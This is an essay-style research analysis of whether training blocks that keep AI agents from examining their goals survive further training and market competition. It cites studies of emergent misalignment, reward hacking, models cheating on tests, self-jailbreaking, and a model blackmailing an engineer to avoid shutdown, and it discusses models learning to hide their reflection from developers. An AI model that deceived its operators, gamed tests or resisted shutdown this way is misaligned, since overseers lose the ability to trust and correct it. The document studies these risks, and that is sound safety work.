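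Soares sees two solutions. Developers could make the fact false, so that however hard an AI thinks about whether to deceive its operators, the right answer is no. For goals, this would be reflective alignment, which would make a block unnecessary. Or developers could ensure that the AI never combines its habits in the dangerous way. He doesn't think this is impossible, but he thinks it requires far more understanding of the AI's mind than penalising bad behaviour in training does.

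The argument depends on the blocked behavior being useful, so it is weaker for goal reflection than for deception. An AI can benefit from deceiving its operators whenever its aims conflict with theirs, but it benefits from examining a goal mainly when the goal is unclear. In the earlier toy example, an agent that was 99% confident of what its goal meant could gain at most 0.1 out of 10 by reflecting, so general habits that got around the block would gain it very little. Soares's dilemma should therefore be most severe for vague goals and long projects, and could be nearly absent when an agent is fixing a bug.

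### Can a habit hold in only some contexts?

A situational block assumes that an agent can reason freely in one setting and not in another. *Context-dependent consequentialism*, an unfinished dialogue that Gillen and Matt MacDermott published in November 2024, discusses whether a capable planner can be divided like this. Their test case is an AI that can complete a six-month machine-learning project. If it ran short of computing power, would it break into a server to get more?

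MacDermott thinks an AI might not even consider taking over a server, because it could know exactly how to do so without ever using that knowledge when it plans. Similarly, it could choose chess moves by searching ahead but choose jokes by repeating ones it has heard, without regard to their effect. He suspects that becoming more capable mostly means accumulating better habits, and that these can add up to competent planning in one area without spreading to all others.

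Gillen thinks this becomes less plausible as an AI gets more capable. Research constantly requires noticing that something is missing and then going to find it. An AI that has learned to do this in thousands of different settings would have to fail to do it in this one. He claims that he could find more than ten parts of any truly novel six-month project that are less like the training data than getting hold of extra processors is. MacDermott had no refutation but wasn't convinced either. He pointed to the "reversal curse", in which a model can name Tom Cruise's mother but, asked about Mary Lee Pfeiffer, can't name her son. What a model can use evidently depends on context in fairly arbitrary ways. (This gap closes if the prompt contains the fact, as the seller's request contains the conflict between honesty and helpfulness.)

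MacDermott then offered three thought experiments:

- A model learns to output only "blah" whenever "blah" appears in the prompt, and otherwise plans normally.
- A model learns never to use the letter "g" in its chain of thought.
- A model learns to favour the research style of the AI scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, because another model scores its chain of thought for this.

For "blah", MacDermott expects the model to learn a simple rule that bypasses its planning, and Gillen came to agree. In the other two cases, MacDermott expects the training to change which ideas the model comes up with, but not the goal it plans towards. They disagreed less about the letter "g" than it first seemed. MacDermott expects the model to partly work around the ban but use fewer methods with names like "graph aggregation". Gillen accepts this for problems with many solutions, but if a problem has only one, he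 expects the model to find it even if it contains many g's, because training would have penalised a model that didn't.

The experiments that banned reflection words fit both of them. Models that couldn't write "wait" often did less redundant checking, as MacDermott would predict. When they had made an actual error, some flagged it in other words.

Gillen thought that many different internal changes could produce the same research style, and that they would last for different lengths of time. If the style were only a habit, the agent might notice after six months of research that it rarely comes up with certain kinds of ideas. It would then try to correct this, perhaps by studying how other researchers find theirs. An agent that wanted to work in that style would plausibly keep doing so even after discovering that the style interfered with another goal.

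If a block is a habit, a good planner has reason to treat it as a fault, and a better planner will find it sooner. If the agent instead values leaving its goals alone, it has no reason to fight the block, so it wastes less effort. But developers then have to get that value exactly right, and unreflective alignment was supposed to make that kind of precision unnecessary. Gillen made a similar point about rules against certain strategies. He thought a planner with such rules could exist and be stable, but that putting the rules in would be about as hard as giving it the right goals.

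### Six months on an impossible problem

The argument continued in the comments on *Context-dependent consequentialism*, this time between Gillen and Lucassen. Gillen and MacDermott hadn't reached the question of what happens when the model reflects, so Gillen guessed at MacDermott's answer. He shared the guess that developers could suppress reflection at a "small-ish capability penalty" by training the model on examples of not reflecting, even where reflection is obviously useful. Gillen warned that this was probably wrong, but people sometimes treat it as MacDermott's position.

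Lucassen recognised his own view in them. He hoped an agent could plan well enough to be useful, but not so thoroughly that it notices and tries to resolve every conflict in its instructions. People seem to manage this. His example was an accountant who works for the Nazis for 40 years and thinks only about the accounts.

Gillen found the example unconvincing and thought the sweet spot probably doesn't exist. He asked for a task on which an AI would be significantly more useful than people are now, but which didn't involve occasionally failing and rethinking high-level strategy. That request is fair. Bookkeeping almost never fails in a way that forces the bookkeeper to ask what the books are for, so the accountant, like the chemist who never has to date a rock, can usually do the job without thinking about the blocked subject.

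Lucassen accepted that the example was weaker than he had thought, and that he wouldn't want to rely on models landing in the sweet spot by default. But he didn't think Gillen's challenge ruled out a deliberate block, because an agent can fail and rethink any number of times as long as the rethinking never goes above a certain level. He noted that an agent can be pathologically persistent as well as pathologically flaky, and that it doesn't seem hard to train a model to be too persistent in some areas and normal in others. He was unsure how robust the boundaries would have to be.

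Gillen agreed that someone could build such a patch, but only with a deep understanding of the model's internals. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights in training, wouldn't produce a robust one. The patch would still have to work after the model had spent six months on an impossible problem, even while it was getting in the way of the solution.

He is probably right about six months on an impossible problem, but few jobs are like that, and developers control more of the situation than his account suggests. Unless an agent's weights change while it works, the patch doesn't weaken. But it has more to deal with as the agent's notes fill up with failed attempts that all point to the same conclusion. Developers could restart the agent from older notes or give the problem to a fresh copy. Either would throw away some of what the agent had learned, and on a hard problem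 the record of what failed may be the most valuable thing it has. Lucassen's restarts therefore lose more useful work the later in a project they happen.

### Does narrow training stay narrow?

Gillen's claim about gradient descent is partly testable, because researchers have tried to teach models a narrow bad habit and checked how far it spread. The clearest attempt is *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, by Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025). Training a Qwen model on bad medical advice made it misaligned in general, and it gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to medicine. Mixing good advice on other subjects into the training data didn't solve the problem.

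They did succeed when they added a penalty for changing the model's behaviour elsewhere. Roughly, training then minimised

$$L = L_{\text{medical}} + \lambda\, D_{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{new}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{old}}\big)$$

The first term rewards learning the bad medical advice. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, measures how far the new model's output has moved from the old model's on prompts about other subjects. The resulting model gave bad medical advice and otherwise behaved normally.

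So a penalty can keep narrow training narrow, but the narrow version was less natural for the network. The general version fitted the training data with a smaller change to the weights and held up better when the researchers added random noise. When they removed the penalty and continued training, the narrow model drifted back towards general misalignment. This gives some support to Gillen, since ordinary training didn't produce the narrow patch or preserve it.

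The equivalent danger for a subject filter in the weights is that "don't think too hard about what you're doing" is easier to learn than "don't examine your top-level goals". Training on thirty censored answers about Taiwan had a mild effect of this sort, causing a model to skip its reasoning on some chemistry questions. Developers could add the same kind of penalty, but it only protects thoughts like those in the comparison data. A filter for medical advice can use comparison data on nearly any other subject, but a filter for goal reflection would need many examples of useful thinking that resembles goal reflection, such as an agent abandoning an approach or working out what a vague request means. Someone has to collect these examples and decide whether each one counts as goal reflection.

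The comparison may be too pessimistic. Giving harmful advice fits a general character that models have already learned from their training data, and further training can bring out that whole character at once. It isn't clear that models have learned a similar character that doesn't examine its goals, although "obedient and incurious" comes close.

Limiting a behaviour to certain situations seems much easier than limiting it to certain subjects. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o to write insecure code only when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt. The resulting model was misaligned on many subjects besides coding when the trigger was present, and behaved normally when it was absent.

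The same split later appeared, unplanned, in a more realistic setting. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) describes a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks and became misaligned more widely. Safety training with ordinary chat prompts made it behave well in chat, but it stayed misaligned when it worked as an agent. This supports MacDermott, because a capable model kept different habits in different contexts. It also suggests that a block trained mostly on conversations may not hold during a month of independent work.

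The same researchers found that when they told the model in the training prompts that cheating was acceptable, it still learned to cheat, but the wider misalignment largely disappeared. Apparently the model no longer took the cheating as a sign of what sort of model it was. Developers might use a similar method for a block, though nobody is known to have tried it. They could give a limited reason for the block in the training prompts, for instance that the user decides what takes priority in this deployment. The model might then learn to leave that decision alone without learning to avoid hard questions in general.

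These results suggest that a situational block reduces capability the least of the three designs. If it is active on one task in ten and lowers success on those tasks by five percentage points, overall success falls by half a point. A developer can switch it on with a line in the model's instructions, so the model doesn't have to judge whether the setting is dangerous. But the average doesn't show which tasks are affected. Developers would probably want the block on long, important tasks with access to valuable systems, which are also the tasks most likely to need a change at the top of the stack.

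An agent that remembers its work can also carry conclusions from one setting to another. Suppose it decides during a harmless job, with the block off, that helpfulness should never outrank honesty, and writes this in its notes. The next day it reads the note while managing the seller's accounts. The block doesn't prevent this, because the agent has already done the reflection. Developers could keep the notes from the two settings apart, but then the agent couldn't use anything else it had learned in the harmless job when managing the accounts.

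## Would training or competition remove the block?

Developers usually keep training a model after installing a safeguard. Later training rewards success on other tasks, and once released, the model competes with others that may have no block. If the block makes the model worse at its work, training or competition could remove it unintentionally. Whether that happens depends on more than how much worse the model performs.

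### When can reinforcement learning act on a block?

Reinforcement learning compares things the model has done. A common method has the model attempt the same task several times, scores each attempt, and makes the better attempts more likely. Such training can therefore weaken a block only if the loss of capability lowers the model's scores, and if the model occasionally gets past the block and scores higher because it did.

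The scores can easily fail to reflect the lost capability. If the grader of the product report only checks that it is complete and well written, an agent that never works out what honesty requires will score as well as one that does. If the grader asks the seller for a rating, an agent that thinks the conflict through and includes the safety complaints will probably score worse. Reflection raises the score only if the grader penalises leaving the complaints out.

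The second condition has a simple mathematical form. Let $f$ be the probability that the model reflects on its goals during an attempt, and $\Delta$ the average reward it gains by doing so. If $J$ is the model's average reward and $\theta$ is the log-odds of reflecting, then

$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = f(1-f)\,\Delta$$

The left side is how strongly training pushes the model towards more reflection. Under a complete block, $f$ is zero, so the push is zero no matter how useful reflection would have been. Under a nearly complete block, the push is tiny. If the model reflects in one attempt out of 100,000 and makes 16 attempts at each task, only about one task in 6,000 will include a reflective attempt to compare with the others.

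Methods that train reflection directly have the same limitation. *ReflectPO* (2026) teaches agents to notice and correct their own deviations, partly by comparing branches of the same run that had different outcomes. If goal reflection were completely blocked, the agent would not examine its goals in any branch.

Training on text avoids the problem, because a model can pick up a habit it has never shown by imitating reflection that somebody else has written down. There is some evidence of this for ordinary mistakes. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026), agents trained on the shortest example runs made an error, repaired it and succeeded 27 times on a set of 36 tasks. Agents trained on runs four times as long did so 42 times. But the longer runs also made agents better at avoiding errors, and the share of successes that involved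 a repair rose only from 39% to 44%.

Developers who want to keep a block would therefore have to monitor the text the model is trained on as well as the behavior they reward. That is difficult because people have written so much about reconsidering what they want from life.

### Task training pushes both ways

Herd's essay *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* describes how training on long tasks discourages an agent from changing its goal but encourages it to think carefully about what the goal means. The reward arrives at the end and affects every thought that led to it, so training shapes the agent's reasoning in both ways, as well as its actions.

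Herd doesn't predict which effect will be stronger, because that depends on where the model's reasoning tends to go during training. In the equation, when $\Delta$ is negative, the pressure against reflection shrinks along with $f$, so it fades as reflection becomes rare. A deployment that gives the agent stronger reasons to think about its goals than training did could therefore overcome the inhibition.

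As a toy example, suppose that reflecting on goals raises the success rate by 20 percentage points on tasks where goals conflict, and lowers it by 2 points on all other tasks because it takes time. If 5% of training tasks contain a conflict, reflection lowers the average success rate by 0.9 points, and training favours the block. The two effects balance when about 9% of tasks contain a conflict. This assumes that the model reflects on every task. A model that can recognise conflicts does best by reflecting only on those tasks, and training can teach it to do so if it already sometimes reflects on them.

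Developers could also strengthen the block deliberately by grading the model's reasoning. Herd thinks this might work but doubts developers would do it thoroughly enough, because one lapse might be enough to defeat the block in an agent that remembers its conclusions, and companies in a race have little short-term reason to prevent rare lapses.

### A small loss over many steps

Suppose an agent without a block makes an uncorrected error on 0.10% of its steps, a block raises this to 0.12%, and one uncorrected error makes the task fail. An agent with error rate $e$ then completes a task of $n$ steps with probability $(1-e)^n$. The last column of the table shows roughly how many runs of each agent a tester would need for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

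| Steps in the task | Success without a block | Success with a block | Runs of each agent needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.0% | 98.8% | 43,000 |
| 100 | 90.5% | 88.7% | 4,600 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 30% | 800 |

The block would be almost unnoticeable on 10-step tasks, but on 1,000-step tasks an agent with the block fails about one in five of the jobs that an agent without it would have finished. This difference is the best reason to think that training on longer tasks could start to remove a block that training on short tasks left in place.

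The loss matters more to the outcome of a single job when tasks are longer, but detecting it takes more steps in total. Each of the 800 runs takes 1,000 steps, so the tester needs 800,000 steps per agent, compared with 430,000 for the 10-step tasks.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same formula to find the longest task that a model completes with probability $s$, given its accuracy $p$ on each step:

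$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

With $s$ at one half, the formula gives 693 steps for the agent without a block and 577 for the agent with one, so the block cuts the number of steps by a sixth. The paper states that the formula assumes accuracy stays constant throughout a task and the model never corrects itself, but both assumptions are doubtful.

### Does the error rate stay constant?

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that real agents fail at a constant rate. He used data from METR, a research group that measures what agents can do, and expressed the length of each task as the time a person needs for it. If the rate is constant, each agent has a half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. The longest task an agent completes 80% of the time should then be about a third as long as the longest one it completes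 half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the two lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter, which is close enough given the noise.

Ord suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks, all of which must succeed, and that agents are bad at recovering from earlier mistakes. He warned that the pattern might not hold for other kinds of tasks. He changed his mind in February 2026, when he accepted Gus Hamilton's analysis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. In that analysis, the failure rate falls as a task proceeds for every model tested.

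That conclusion may have been premature. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that you can't tell from curves like METR's whether the failure rate falls during a task or the tasks are a mixture of easy and hard ones. Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of failing at each step on half of its tasks and a 1% chance on the other half. Its average chance of failing starts at 0.55% per step. By step 500 it has failed on nearly all of the harder tasks, so the average among the surviving runs is about 0.11%, although the risk never changed within any task.

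Running the same task more than once can help show whether an agent's failure rate changes as it works. If the rate is constant, two successful runs of a one-hour task are as likely as one successful run of a similar two-hour task. If the rate rises during a run, the two short runs are more likely to both succeed. When Zhao applied this to METR's data, none of the main analyses gave clear evidence of a falling rate for any model. For the five best models in the older of two data releases, the results suggested that the rate rises at least part of the time. But this depends on assumptions the data can't confirm, and the result disappears in the newer release when the analysis uses only tasks that people were timed on. Even a real rise might only mean that difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a person needs.

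Fortunately, the comparison between an agent with a block and one without doesn't depend much on this dispute. If the block raises the risk of failure by a fifth at every point in a task, then

$$S_{\text{block}} = S^{1.2}$$

where $S$ is the probability of success without the block. On a task where the agent without a block succeeds 37% of the time, the other succeeds 30% of the time, whether the risk rises, falls or stays constant. What does matter is whether the block adds the same proportion throughout. It might add more towards the end of a hard project, when the agent has tried everything except questioning the goal.

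The assumption that agents never correct themselves is a bigger problem. Sinha and colleagues gave models the trivial task of adding up numbers from a list one at a time, and planted errors in the record of their earlier answers. The more errors the record contained, the more new ones the models made. Larger models had the same weakness, but recent models that reason before answering largely avoided it. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) also found that accuracy per step fell during long runs, from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last, although the tasks were artificial and many of the models were old or small.

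*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides the most realistic figures, from 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science. After a first mistake, agents solved the task in only 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never detected the mistake. One wrong step made the next step 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong. Software-engineering agents often missed their own mistakes but recovered with the help of error messages and failing tests. Computer-use agents noticed more of their mistakes but stayed stuck.

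These results affect how many corrections a block must prevent to increase uncorrected errors by a fifth. An agent that corrects 30% of its mistakes leaves 70% uncorrected. To raise that to 84%, the block would have to prevent nearly half of the agent's corrections, and goal reflection is unlikely to contribute to that many. But an agent that corrects 95% of its mistakes leaves only 5% uncorrected, so a block that lowers its correction rate to 94% increases its uncorrected errors by a fifth. The same block could therefore be harmless in today's agents and harmful in much better ones, even if it stops no more thoughts.

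Training that rewards success would improve today's agents far more by teaching them to use evidence of errors than by letting them examine their values. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Claude read 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The original error typically occurred about a fifth of the way through. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those, no agent acted on it.

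### Mathematics training that weakened refusals

Further training can damage a safeguard without targeting it. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2026) examined nine models, with 0.6 billion to 32 billion weights, that had received extra training in reasoning on harmless material in subjects like mathematics, science and programming. They gave each model 313 clearly harmful requests and had another model rate the answers for harm on a five-point scale.

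The models gave unsafe answers to fewer than 5% of the requests before the reasoning training and to between 60% and 95% afterwards. Three of the models could still classify the requests as safe or unsafe with 95% to 99% accuracy. The models' chains of thought often identified a problem and then justified answering anyway, although a search of one model's training data found none of the phrases it commonly used to do so.

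The evidence suggests that the models' refusals weakened as a side effect of training, not because they got in the way of what was being trained. Refusing to help with crimes doesn't make a model worse at algebra, so a model couldn't have earned a better score by refusing less. At least five of the nine models had learned only by imitating written reasoning, with no reward for one attempt over another. In the model that Yong and Bach examined most closely, training had increased a general tendency to comply, which weakened its refusals.

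Yong and Bach retrained one model with 50 examples of careful reasoning about safety mixed into its 1,000 reasoning examples. The retrained model refused more than 95% of the harmful requests, and its reasoning scores didn't fall. This is further evidence that refusals hadn't been hurting the model's performance, since restoring them should otherwise have lowered the scores.

Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, found that training in mathematical reasoning often made models worse at following instructions, especially in long answers. Simple interventions that partly restored this ability also lowered their reasoning performance. If the block is an instruction in the prompt, a model that has become worse at following instructions will probably follow it less reliably.

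OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reports that control over the chain of thought can also decline, as it did for an open model during reinforcement learning. A model with less control might let more forbidden thoughts into its reasoning, which would provide some of the comparisons that a complete block prevents. But a model could lose control over how it writes without losing its aversion to a subject. To show that training selects against a block on goal reflection, an experiment would have to find that models with a weaker block scored higher because they reflected, and that training then weakened the block further. Neither this work nor Yong and Bach's study did that.

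The study gives developers a practical reason to retest a block after every round of training. Training a model on algebra, for example, could remove the block even if the block did not reduce the model's capabilities.

### What developers compete on

Competition selects between whole models, and the block is a small part of what distinguishes them. A company whose model has the block can easily outsell a rival whose model doesn't if it has better data or more computing power. The company may also never find out how much the block reduces its model's capability, because that would mean training a second version without it.

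The loss in the earlier example would set a developer back only slightly. The length of task that agents can complete has been doubling about every seven months, according to the METR data that Ord used. At that pace, a block that shortens this length by a sixth would delay the developer by a little under two months. The delay would be closer to three months if the failure rate falls during a task, as Hamilton's analysis suggested, and about one month if it rises steeply.

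A two-month delay could still matter to the leading developers. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives scores of 166, 164 and 162 for three leading models on Epoch AI's index of capabilities. With gaps this small, a developer might well remove anything it knew was lowering its model's score by a point or two. But the overall leader was three points behind Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering, so buyers had reason to choose different models for different work. The two models that led the index in November also failed to meet Epoch's standard for employees, so buyers may learn little about real work from a one-point difference on the index.

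Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities they track are also becoming harder to measure. Cheating is one cause. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same setup. The model exploited bugs in the tests or used forbidden methods, and its measured ability depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts. If a block made a model less likely to reason its way into breaking a test's rules, that model would lose ground to cheating rivals when testers missed the cheating and gain ground when they caught it.

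Competition on price could also favour a block. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) says that Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models on sale, is already too expensive to be worth using for many tasks. Buyers who give up capability to save money might accept a small further loss from a block, particularly if the block also saved computation.

Buyers also care about rare disasters. Suppose a 1,000-step job is worth \$100 if it succeeds. An agent without a block succeeds 37% of the time, but once in 10,000 runs its reasoning leads it to do \$100,000 of damage. On average, each run is worth \$37 minus \$10, or \$27. An agent with a block that always prevents the damage succeeds only 30% of the time, but its runs are worth \$30 on average, so a well-informed buyer should prefer it.

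Few buyers are that well informed. One who tries each agent 500 times will probably notice that the agent with the block fails more often, but has only a 5% chance of seeing the damage that the agent without it does. If the damage falls on someone else, the buyer may not count it. Safety tests, insurance and legal liability can make up for this, as long as the tests look for goal changes on long jobs. Without these measures, competition would tend to favour the agent without the block.

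### Training models to reason about values

Developers can also compete by making a block unnecessary. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for ways to stop Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Training on situations much like the test improved test scores but not the results of separate audits. They then trained a model to give good advice to people facing ethical dilemmas. The model's own misbehaviour on the test fell to about zero, even though people, rather than the AI, faced the dilemmas in the training data. According to Anthropic, 3 million tokens of such advice worked as well as 84 million tokens of data resembling the test.

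This is encouraging for anyone who would rather have a model reason about values than avoid the subject. It also shows how text can supply the reflection that a block would keep out of reinforcement learning. Anthropic already uses such text: *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values the company intends its models to have and says that it plays a crucial role in their training. It would be strange to train a model on a long discussion of its own values and priorities while completely blocking it from thinking about them.

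But advising someone else about honesty is different from asking whether one should care about honesty at all. The experiments measured behaviour in dilemmas. They didn't test whether the models' values would survive months of reflection or whether the models became better planners. Anthropic may have trained a model that reasons well from its values without ever questioning them. If so, that model would lose less capability than one blocked from all thought about values, but its alignment might still be unreflective.

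### Disappear, narrow or persist?

| Outcome | What would bring it about | What would happen to the capability cost |
|---|---|---|
| The block disappears | The model sometimes reflects and scores higher for it, or unrelated training wears the block away | It falls to zero |
| The block narrows | Training restores useful thoughts that the block stopped by mistake | It falls on most tasks but remains where goals conflict |
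| The block persists | The scores don't reveal the loss, the model never reflects, or developers keep renewing the block | It stays the same or grows as tasks get longer |

Ordinary reinforcement learning seems most likely to narrow a block. Suppose a clumsy block interferes with two kinds of thought that are equally useful when they occur. The agent still reconsiders a failing approach in one attempt out of 20, but it examines its top-level goals in only one out of 100,000. By the equation for $f$, training initially pushes about 5,000 times harder towards reconsidering approaches than towards examining goals. It could repair most of the over-blocking before noticeably affecting goal reflection. Developers would see the model's scores recover and might conclude that the block now barely reduced performance, which would be true for the tasks they trained on.

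The block might then disappear entirely, even if training never rewards the agent for examining its goals. If Lucassen is right that stepping back is one general skill, an agent that relearns to step back from its approaches will start to do the same with its goals. The evidence on whether narrow training has only narrow effects is too mixed to rule this out.

Training against written reflection could also just teach the model to disguise its reflection. The model would then lose less capability, but the block would also protect less, while still appearing to work in the developers' records.

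A block is easiest to keep in place when it sits outside the model. Reinforcement learning can't remove a separate filter, although it can teach the model to write in ways that get past it. A block in the weights needs maintenance, and Yong and Bach's 50 examples suggest that this could take little data. Refusals are an unusually easy case, though, because people readily agree on which requests are harmful. Examples of goal reflection are harder to tell apart from ordinary reconsideration, and developers would have to keep adding new ones as the model took on longer projects.
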